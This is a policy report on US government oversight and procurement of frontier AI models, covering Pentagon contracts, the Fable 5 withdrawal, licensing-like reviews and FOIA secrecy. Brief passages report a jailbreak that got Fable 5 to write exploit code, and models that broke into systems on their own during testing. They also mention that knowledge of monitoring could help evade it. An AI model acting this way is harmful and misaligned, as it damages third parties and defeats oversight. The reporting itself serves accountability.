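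Screening staff and controlling access for the Pentagon should help a lab protect its model weights as well as the government's files. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could run the model without the lab's monitoring and train away its refusals. But working for the Pentagon also gives US adversaries more reason to attack the lab.

The benefit may not extend to the whole company. A facility clearance covers how a company handles classified information, and a cloud authorization covers a particular service. A lab could meet both requirements and still have weaker protection for the systems it uses to train its next model.

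Secure storage also does not prevent a model from misbehaving. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that helped The Intercept obtain the contracts, pointed out that technology that had recently hacked websites on its own was now informing military decisions. She was apparently referring to the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. Vetting a company's staff and buildings does not catch that kind of failure.

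### Safety frameworks and system cards

A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is the report of test results that a lab publishes with a new model. Labs designed both for general releases, and it matters a lot whether they also apply to a version that only soldiers and intelligence analysts can use.

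According to the August ruling, Anthropic protects its commercial model through training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy, and Claude Gov has some of these protections but with a weaker usage policy and weaker monitoring. The ruling's account of the facts does not say whether Anthropic puts Claude Gov through its safety framework separately or relies on tests of the commercial model. The other three labs have not had to give a court a comparable account of their government models, and the contracts that The Intercept obtained do not settle this question for any of the four.

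Test results from a commercial model would carry over only in part to a version adapted for government use. If the two versions share most of their training, they should score similarly on a test of how much they know about nerve agents. They may not score similarly on a test of how often they refuse to share that knowledge, because the lab has changed when the model refuses. For example, if a system card reports that the commercial version refuses 99 percent of dangerous chemistry questions, that figure would be of almost no use in predicting the behavior of a version adapted to answer such questions for weapons inspectors.

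There is a reasonable case for applying looser rules to government models, since their users are identifiable, work on controlled networks, and in some cases need dangerous information to do their jobs. But this argument addresses misuse by outsiders. It is weaker for errors and for AI agents taking actions nobody requested, which can happen whether or not the user has a clearance. A sensible framework could relax its refusal rules for government models while keeping, or even tightening, its tests of how they behave when acting on their own.

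### Is the Pentagon a good check on reliability?

Supporters of military work can argue that a demanding customer improves a product. Under the 2025 agreements, the Pentagon may share test data and briefings that could show labs where their models fail on tasks the labs could not otherwise see. Users with access to several models can also compare them and stop using the worst.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, says that letting labs judge the risks of their own products when lives are at stake is a "subversion of democratic processes." Her criticism is persuasive, although the law on warnings weakens it slightly. A lab that describes a danger to the Pentagon in writing improves its position in a later lawsuit, so it has a legal reason to disclose risks as well as a commercial reason to play them down.

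The most telling evidence against the labs on reliability is Amodei's own warning that Claude was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare, which he stuck to even when his company lost business over it. Anthropic also stated in its declarations that language models can reach mistaken judgments and that the risks grow when they act with little supervision, and the government did not dispute this. By March 2026 the military was nevertheless using Claude to help identify targets in Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal story that The Intercept cited. A person may have checked every target, so this does not show that the military was using Claude for the purpose Amodei had ruled out, but it does mean that errors could already have very serious consequences.

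The public evidence on the other side is mostly impressions, such as Michael's remarks on which models Maven's users preferred. Users may prefer a model's answers without having checked them. Some may also have little choice about using AI. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring in a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official sensibly wanted them to learn a new skill, but heavy use under such a rule is not evidence that the models are reliable.

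The table separates what the record shows about each pressure from what still has to be inferred.

| Pressure | Observed | Inferred | Likely effect on caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition over terms | Rivals signed while Anthropic held out | Rivalry caused them to accept looser terms | Less |
| Fewer refusals | A disputed Pentagon draft; the CDC's complaint and Anthropic's fix | Government models make more errors on tasks that commercial ones refuse | Probably less |
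| Liability | Rulings on a helicopter and a military base | How courts would treat a language model | Mixed |
| Military testing | The Pentagon and cloud providers evaluate each Claude model | The tests catch serious errors, and other labs' models get the same scrutiny | More |
| Security requirements | Long vetting and cloud approvals for Anthropic | Better protection for the lab's research systems too | More |
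| Safety frameworks | Claude Gov keeps some commercial safeguards | Published test results hold for government models | Unclear |

The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about who should do the testing. The Pentagon's testers are independent of the lab, which answers part of Khlaaf's objection, but they work for the customer, a department whose leader has described testing as an obstacle. They have good reason to find a model that gives soldiers bad instructions, but much less reason to report that a model is too willing to help with surveillance or that a program their own leaders want is not ready. An assessor with a security clearance who worked for neither the lab nor the Pentagon could test for both kinds of problem.

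## What follows when the government is both customer and regulator?

The Pentagon tests the models it plans to use, and since June 2026 the federal government has also reviewed some models before their public release. *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article (Conner, 2026), calls the result a de facto licensing system. One of the main testers is the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, so a lab may need its customer's approval before it can sell a new model to anyone else.

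A customer has good reason to test a product thoroughly, because its own people suffer when the product fails. But dependence on the product also gives it a reason to be lenient. Suppose testers find that a model used by thousands of military planners also gives amateurs effective help with hacking. Withdrawing the model would disrupt the planners' work, so officials might settle for a weak fix. They would have less reason to do so if the planners could switch to a rival's model the same day. The Pentagon's policy of using several suppliers should therefore make strict regulation less disruptive.

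Officials could also use their power over releases to get better terms as a customer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use early access to new models to win concessions from developers. A lab that expects to earn billions from a launch would be unwise to risk that launch over one clause in a $200 million contract.

The NSA has a further conflict because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the agency has a duty to warn about it but also a reason to want it for its own use, ideally before anyone else has it.

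### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

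A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may therefore have to wait much longer than 30 days. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the White House pulled that draft on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American labs back in competition with Chinese ones.

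Participation is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorize a licensing requirement. It also gives no one a right to sue under it. Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency must usually publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it.

The order's threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered for being bad at choosing military targets. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations called defining a covered model the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers stayed out or if 30 days was too short. It also noted that participating labs might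 face probing questions about their training data and model design. As both regulator and customer, the government could use the answers to compare suppliers as well as to judge risk.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released on June 9. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A source who described the dispute from Anthropic's side told Axios that the company had received explicit approval to deploy it.

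Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards through prompting. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction.

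According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 that afternoon to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing that the directive meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

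The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was not very dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. The government said it ran its own tests. It had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* examined the order's legal basis, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

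Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers thought both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they did, CAISI may still have wanted this gap closed, but withdrawing the model from every customer was a harsh response.

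The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and access returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had promised to give officials more early access, have its staff work alongside government evaluators, and provide computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the company made the promises while the government controlled access to its most valuable product, so Davis Wright Tremaine's concern about concessions was reasonable. But none of the published promises concerns mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow the Pentagon.

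The evidence that the withdrawal was further punishment for that refusal is weak, even though the administration had been fighting Anthropic for almost four months. The warning came from a company with money invested in Anthropic, and the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, led the response. Two weeks later, the administration also restrained OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. But officials treated Anthropic more severely by taking away a model that people were already using, and they have not explained why a flaw that other models shared justified this.

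### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

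OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it said it had "shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports stricter terms than that statement suggests. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected government approval of each customer or a limit of around 20 partners. The company said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch.

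In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his employer, the liberal Center for American Progress, Conner argues that this amounts to licensing. He says a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just shown what it can do to a company's products. His argument is supported by Secretary Lutnick, who wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, CyberScoop reported. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was also pressing Meta to join the reviews.

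Conner is right that the system works like licensing in practice, although no law requires a license and two cases within a month do not show how the government will treat every future model. The system is worse for the labs than formal licensing in one respect, because they cannot rely on published standards or a clear route of appeal. The administration finalized its framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps that of a company in which the president's family had invested, though he gives no evidence that this has happened.

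The labs and their critics disagree more about how the government should use this power than about whether it should have it. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and wants Congress to write the rules, including disclosure and court review. On the day it lost Fable 5, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set by statute.

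### Who tests the models, and who uses them

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a civilian tester of frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every lab or require the institute to publish its findings.

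The NSA is much less separate from the buyers. It was reportedly already using Mythos in the spring. The order gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models were covered. Three days later, on June 5, a presidential memorandum directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA therefore has instructions both to speed up the use of these models and to judge how dangerous they are.

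| Body | Part in reviewing models | Position as a customer |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered; assessed Anthropic's fixes | Reportedly an early user of Mythos |
| Rest of the Pentagon | Had to clear Fable 5's return | Main military buyer |
| CAISI | Tests models and safeguards | Mainly a testing body |
| Commerce Department's leaders | Imposed and lifted the export controls | No large known AI contract |
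| Treasury | Helps design the framework; leads work on sharing software flaws | Stopped using Claude in March |
| White House cyber and science offices | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Mainly policy offices |

These bodies do not always agree. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, other officials were discussing work with it on Mythos. Those talks were still going on in late August and covered "an array of sensitive contexts", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Bessent, who had warned early about Mythos, worked with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to bring the company back into talks.

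On June 27 Axios reported that other agencies had found Fable 5 safe to return but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. They presumably did, since the model was back within days. The Pentagon could defend approving the model for the public while rejecting it for military use, because a safe model may still refuse tasks that a commander needs done. But Michael, the under secretary, had also warned of hidden backdoors in Claude, and it is hard to see why the department would approve the model for banks and hospitals if it took that warning seriously.

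In early September the split became public. Lutnick told an Axios interviewer, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company had done what the government asked. A day later, Michael posted on X that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael was legally correct, because one of the two designations remained in force.

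When government departments disagree, a lab has some protection, since a company that has angered one department may find help in another. The disagreement also makes personal access more valuable. Amazon's warning reached the president's circle because Jassy could speak directly to Treasury Secretary Bessent. A small security firm that found the same flaw might have waited weeks for a reply, and a small lab might not have had an ally like Bessent to help it recover.

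### Ownership stakes

A government that owned part of a lab would have an investor's interest in it, as well as a customer's and a regulator's. The Trump administration has already bought into other strategic companies. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. In August of that year, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Pentagon leaders were considering stakes in large defense contractors too.

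Suppose the government owned 10 percent of a lab worth $800 billion, and government testers wanted to delay one of the lab's models. If the delay reduced the lab's value by 5 percent, the government's shares would lose $4 billion, 20 times the maximum value of each lab's 2025 Pentagon agreement. Officials might not care about a loss on paper as much as a private investor would. But rival labs would reasonably ask whether the government tested every lab as strictly.

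Shares can also give the public a return on technology that its taxes helped develop, and perhaps a right to information. In June 2026, a Senate defense panel proposed limiting the Pentagon's direct investments, creating an oversight board and requiring briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). The board could help reduce favoritism in choosing investments. To protect model testing, Congress would also have to keep the officials who manage the shares out of decisions about model releases.

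### People who change sides

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about four months after stepping down as head of the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command. Cyber Command signed its small training agreement with OpenAI the following year, and there is no public evidence that Nakasone was involved. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve to advise it part-time, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. OpenAI received its first Pentagon award the same month.

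People also move into government from industry. Emil Michael was an executive at Uber before he became the Pentagon's chief negotiator with the labs. Michael Kratsios, whom Trump chose to run the White House science office, came from Scale AI. That company prepares training data for labs and has Pentagon contracts.

When people move between government and AI labs, they bring expertise the other side needs. Few career officials have trained a large model, and a former NSA director knows a great deal about how foreign spies might steal one. In June, Anthropic made progress partly because its co-founder Tom Brown could go through the model's behavior line by line with government specialists. But an official who hopes to work for a lab may go easy on it, and one who came from a lab may share its assumptions about which risks matter.

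Federal ethics law covers the more obvious abuses. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part. Serving officials must generally stay out of matters that affect their own finances, unless they receive a waiver. Retired four-star officers may not lobby the Pentagon for two years. But none of these rules stops a former official from joining a lab's board, and the rule on officials' finances does not cover someone who merely hopes for a job offer. Nobody has shown that such a move changed a decision about a model, but most of the review process is secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

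### China and France

China's leaders want the roles to overlap. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy, the government encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. A 2017 law obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. Chinese AI companies must also register and pass a security assessment, which deals largely with political content, before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Fusion is probably incomplete in practice, because private firms have their own commercial aims and the army has favored state-owned suppliers. But a Chinese lab could hardly refuse the military's terms in public, sue the government and win most of its case in one court, as Anthropic did.

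France depends heavily on one domestic lab, Mistral. In January 2026, the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement giving all the armed services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The state also owns part of Mistral through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, so it has an interest in the company as both customer and investor.

The French government does not have final authority over AI regulation, because the European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. This separates customer from regulator more than the American system does, but the separation is limited. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. France also helps to write EU law, and in 2023 it pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models while Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in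 it.

### Separating the buyer from the regulator

Security agencies have a strong claim to test the models. Testing whether a model could break into a power grid requires knowledge of weaknesses that the government keeps secret, so testers need clearances. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that much of the government's cyber expertise is in the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the National Cyber Director's office. It questions whether the order gives them too small a role in the new Treasury-led center for sharing software flaws. Keeping tests classified also prevents labs from training their models to pass them.

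Tech Policy Press instead criticized the choice of an intelligence agency as the primary evaluator and asked who would learn its findings. Civilian testers are also more capable than the argument about skills implies. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards alongside the NSA, and Britain's institute, which belongs to a civilian ministry, had examined them before the launch. Clearances are not a permanent barrier either, because the government can grant them to civilian agency staff.

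Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought the promotion was weakening the regulation. Congress abolished the commission and gave civilian safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff also handle classified material. This shows that secret technology can have a regulator that does not also promote it, though the comparison is imperfect because reactors change slowly and a new AI model may be obsolete within months.

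Private auditors are another possibility. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a two-page accord on AI safety. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Outside auditors would not be working for the Pentagon, but they would depend on the labs if the labs chose and paid them.

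The case for the security agencies supports letting them run tests, but it does not show that they should make the final decision. The NSA could measure a model's hacking ability and send the results to a civilian agency with cleared staff, which would weigh them against the benefits of release. That would add a step, and one participant in the June episode thought too many agencies were already involved for a single technical problem. A fixed deadline could limit the delay.

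Moving the decision to a civilian department would not by itself protect a lab from favoritism or revenge. Commerce is a civilian department, but Lutnick still acted at the president's direction when he took Fable 5 offline. A lab would be safer if a statute also required officials to publish their reasons, with secret details removed, and allowed the lab to challenge the decision quickly in court.

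## What can the public and outside researchers still see?

Officials seldom have to publish their reasons for approving or blocking a model. Much of what a lab would normally reveal about its product also stays secret when the customer is the military. Most of what outsiders know about the labs' military work comes from two lawsuits, Anthropic's to save its business and The Intercept's to get the contracts.

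### What normally makes a lab visible

Labs usually publish a system card with each new commercial model, but none is known to have published one for a government model.

Labs also disclose some of their failures. In August, Meta became the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to reveal that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026). The labs ran those tests themselves and were free to describe them. On a classified network, a lab may never learn of a failure, and an engineer who learns of one might not be allowed to disclose it.

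Outside researchers can test a commercial model whenever they like. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards by prompting the model. To do the same with a government model, outsiders would need clearances, access to the network and permission to publish. In June, administration officials told CAISI, the main civilian tester, to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out President Trump's new executive order, according to Gizmodo, which cited The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

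Secrecy can also keep useful research from the public. A team that works out why a model misreads intercepted messages may have learned something that would help a hospital using the same model on patients' notes. But the team could not publish its examples, and nobody outside could repeat the experiment.

Legal disclosure has revealed more, mainly because Anthropic had to explain in court how Claude Gov works. Publicly traded companies must also tell investors about important contracts and risks. But securities rules let them leave out classified information, and an agreement that has committed $2 million is too small to matter to Google's shareholders.

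### The Freedom of Information Act and its exemptions

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act does not cover a company's own files, and it has nine exemptions, four of which come up repeatedly in requests about AI.

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act protects properly classified information. Judges can inspect the documents in private, but they usually accept an agency's plausible account of how disclosure would damage national security. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. The Supreme Court widened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), ruling that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Exemption 5 covers agencies' drafts and internal advice.

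Several exemptions can apply to a single number. Suppose the Pentagon has a report showing that a model mislabels 7 percent of the vehicles in drone video, and a researcher asks for it. The Pentagon might argue that an enemy could learn from the figure how often camouflage works. The lab might object that a rival could use it in a sales pitch. If the report also recommends whether to buy the model, officials could call that part internal advice. The researcher has to defeat every objection that applies, usually without seeing the report.

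The other transaction agreements that the labs signed in 2025, a flexible type of contract, have their own exemption from disclosure. Under 10 U.S.C. 4021, nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to compel the release of a company's proposal and supporting documents for five years after the Pentagon receives them. The exemption also covers business plans and technical information submitted in confidence. FOIA requests therefore can't force the release of papers that a lab filed in spring 2025 until spring 2030, when the models they describe will be long obsolete. The rule encourages newcomers to share their plans with the Pentagon, and five years would be a reasonable wait for an aircraft design.

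A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities and organization, even if the information is unclassified. In 2024, the ACLU sued for studies and roadmaps on the NSA's use of AI (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*). Agency officials had spoken publicly about completing them, but the agency had released none.

Another statute protects information about critical infrastructure. The Pentagon used it to withhold all 5,000 pages it had found on Project Maven, the drone video program that Google left. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Intercept (2019) he doubted that every page had to be withheld. He called the blanket exemption a "path of least resistance", because it lets an agency avoid reviewing the records one by one.

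The government can remove contract records even after publishing them. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that it had deleted public entries for roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with the staffing company ECS Federal. A defense official justified the deletions by citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules. Outsiders know how little the Pentagon had committed to the labs from the same kind of public award data, so a similar deletion would remove one of the few figures they can check.

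### How The Intercept got the contracts

The Intercept asked the Pentagon for its final agreements with the four labs, then sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Suing often helps because agencies commonly miss the Freedom of Information Act's deadline of 20 working days, and a judge can set a schedule and make the government justify what it withholds. The request sensibly excluded drafts, which the Pentagon could easily have refused to release under Exemption 5. The five-year rule was probably less of an obstacle, because it protects what a company submits when seeking an agreement, not the signed agreement.

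The Pentagon released more than 400 pages but redacted many of them heavily, including the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's classified-network agreement. Some of the redactions may be justified, since a full account of how OpenAI monitors its model could help a user evade the monitoring. But it is hard to see how knowing who oversees whom would help an enemy.

In early September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent agreements and for a corrected copy of the disputed "minimal refusal rates" document. The Pentagon says the version Biddle received was only a draft. If so, the Pentagon's own lawyer did not notice at first, and outsiders could hardly be expected to notice either.

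Other requesters have received much less. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes a request for documents about a $109,490 Air Force payment to Ask Sage, the company whose software gives the Army access to commercial models. The Air Force sent back pages that were completely blacked out and would not explain what it had paid for.

### How AI transparency laws treat military work

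Lawmakers have begun to require AI companies and government agencies to publish information without waiting for a request. These rules mostly exempt military work or don't apply when they conflict with it.

| Law or policy | What it requires | Treatment of military work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation of general-purpose models, much of it for regulators only | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes |
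| California's SB 53 | Public safety frameworks, reports on new models, and incident reports to the state | Gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract; allows national security redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, due to begin in January 2027 | Allows redactions; cannot override federal secrecy law |
| US inventories of AI uses | Public lists of agencies' uses of AI | Leave out national security systems; the Pentagon and intelligence agencies need not list individual uses |

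The European exclusion, in Article 2(3), depends on what a system is for, not who runs it, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. Suppose a French ministry and a bank both use Mistral's model. The ministry's targeting system falls outside the act, but Mistral must still document the general-purpose model it sells to the bank. If the ministry later lent its system to the police, the act would apply to that use. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, though a version built only for soldiers could escape most scrutiny.

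California's law covers more military work than its exceptions suggest. A large developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and supplying a model to a customer counts as deployment. A government version that refuses far fewer requests might well count as substantially modified. The lab could redact the report for national security reasons, but it would have to explain why and keep the full text for five years.

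The exception for federal contracts is more troubling. It applies only to a strict conflict, presumably one where the lab could not obey both the law and the contract. But the Pentagon and the lab write the contract, so they could create a conflict by agreeing to keep test results secret. Neither state could make a lab publish classified information anyway, because federal law prevails over state law. A contract term that hid unclassified information merely because it was embarrassing would be much harder to defend.

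Anyone can look up how the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI, but not how U.S. Central Command does. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considered the Biden administration's rules for managing AI risk inadequate and warned that they might weaken under Trump.

### The withheld testing framework

The government also keeps its own rules for reviewing commercial models secret. The White House finished its voluntary framework around August 1 and briefed companies on it three days later. Only participants would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed at the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but not open models, which anyone can download. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

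This arrangement favors companies that officials choose to brief. Industry sources told Semafor that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer usually criticizes AI regulation, but his complaint here is close to that of groups that want more of it.

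Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of presidential power, requested the framework in August and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains that the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the executive branch is deciding, without legislation, which products companies may release and to whom.

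The first release came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blank. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from it except that Michael Kratsios and another White House technology official had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories: the framework itself, the list of "trusted partners" who get models early, the legal authority for the system, and the terms for joining the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. On October 30, the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

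The refusal came with an index describing each document. Agencies prepare these indexes so that a judge can assess their claims. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Another 28 records, mostly emails to labs, name trusted partners cleared for early access. The last is a draft executive order from May 24, which the government cited as its record on legal authority. The government found 60 pages in all and claimed it could not separate out any passage for release.

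The government has a good reason to withhold the partners' names. They came from the labs' confidential customer lists, and if they were published, a hacker who wanted an unreleased model would know whom to attack. The government's argument for withholding the framework is less convincing. According to The Next Web, an official told reporters in the summer that the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage were classified but the framework was not. The official added that the White House would not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. By October, the government was claiming that the framework fell under Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and warning of "grave damage to national security".

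Officials might have classified the document in the meantime, or it might quote the secret threshold. Either would explain the change, but not why all seven pages must stay hidden. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

The government may be keeping decisions about individual models secret, as well as the rules. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". Those may include the models from Anthropic and OpenAI whose restrictions became public in June. If there were others, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated every company alike.

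### The request to pause cryptography research

An NSA request has extended secrecy to cryptography research that the labs did on their own models, outside any known military contract. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and passwords private.

Until recently, Anthropic published such work. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released on July 28, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On November 30 the company published further results on lattice cryptography, the basis for much of the newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

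Other findings were more sensitive. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China might steal the work. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and the next day The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop.

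On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They said they had reported the flaws promptly, consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of in several years.

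The statement did not mention a pause. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post that relies on two unnamed sources, reports that all three companies have stopped this research at the NSA's request. Google nearly halted its work in November, and one source said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do with models, and let the agency see important findings first. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

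The companies also cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* by Shafi Goldwasser (2026), an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She thinks researchers should be careful about disclosing a flaw in a system people already use, because its operators need time to fix it, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it and failed, and that mathematical knowledge will spread beyond one country or a few labs. If American researchers stop looking for flaws, an adversary may find them first. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

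Her argument is strong, and it is supported by two labs having found weaknesses independently. If both could do so within months, a capable lab elsewhere probably could too. The best reply is that a short delay may still be valuable, because even two well-prepared companies need until mid-2027 to replace their encryption, and a finding that exists only in a researcher's notes can still be stolen. That supports a brief pause with a published end date much more than it supports permanent clearance rules, which would exclude many foreign cryptographers and let an agency that also breaks codes see findings first. It is also odd that the companies endorsed an argument against slowing research if they had already stopped their own.

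Outside researchers may also lose access when models refuse their requests. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may block not only criminals but also university cryptographers who want to check a cipher.

### The case for secrecy

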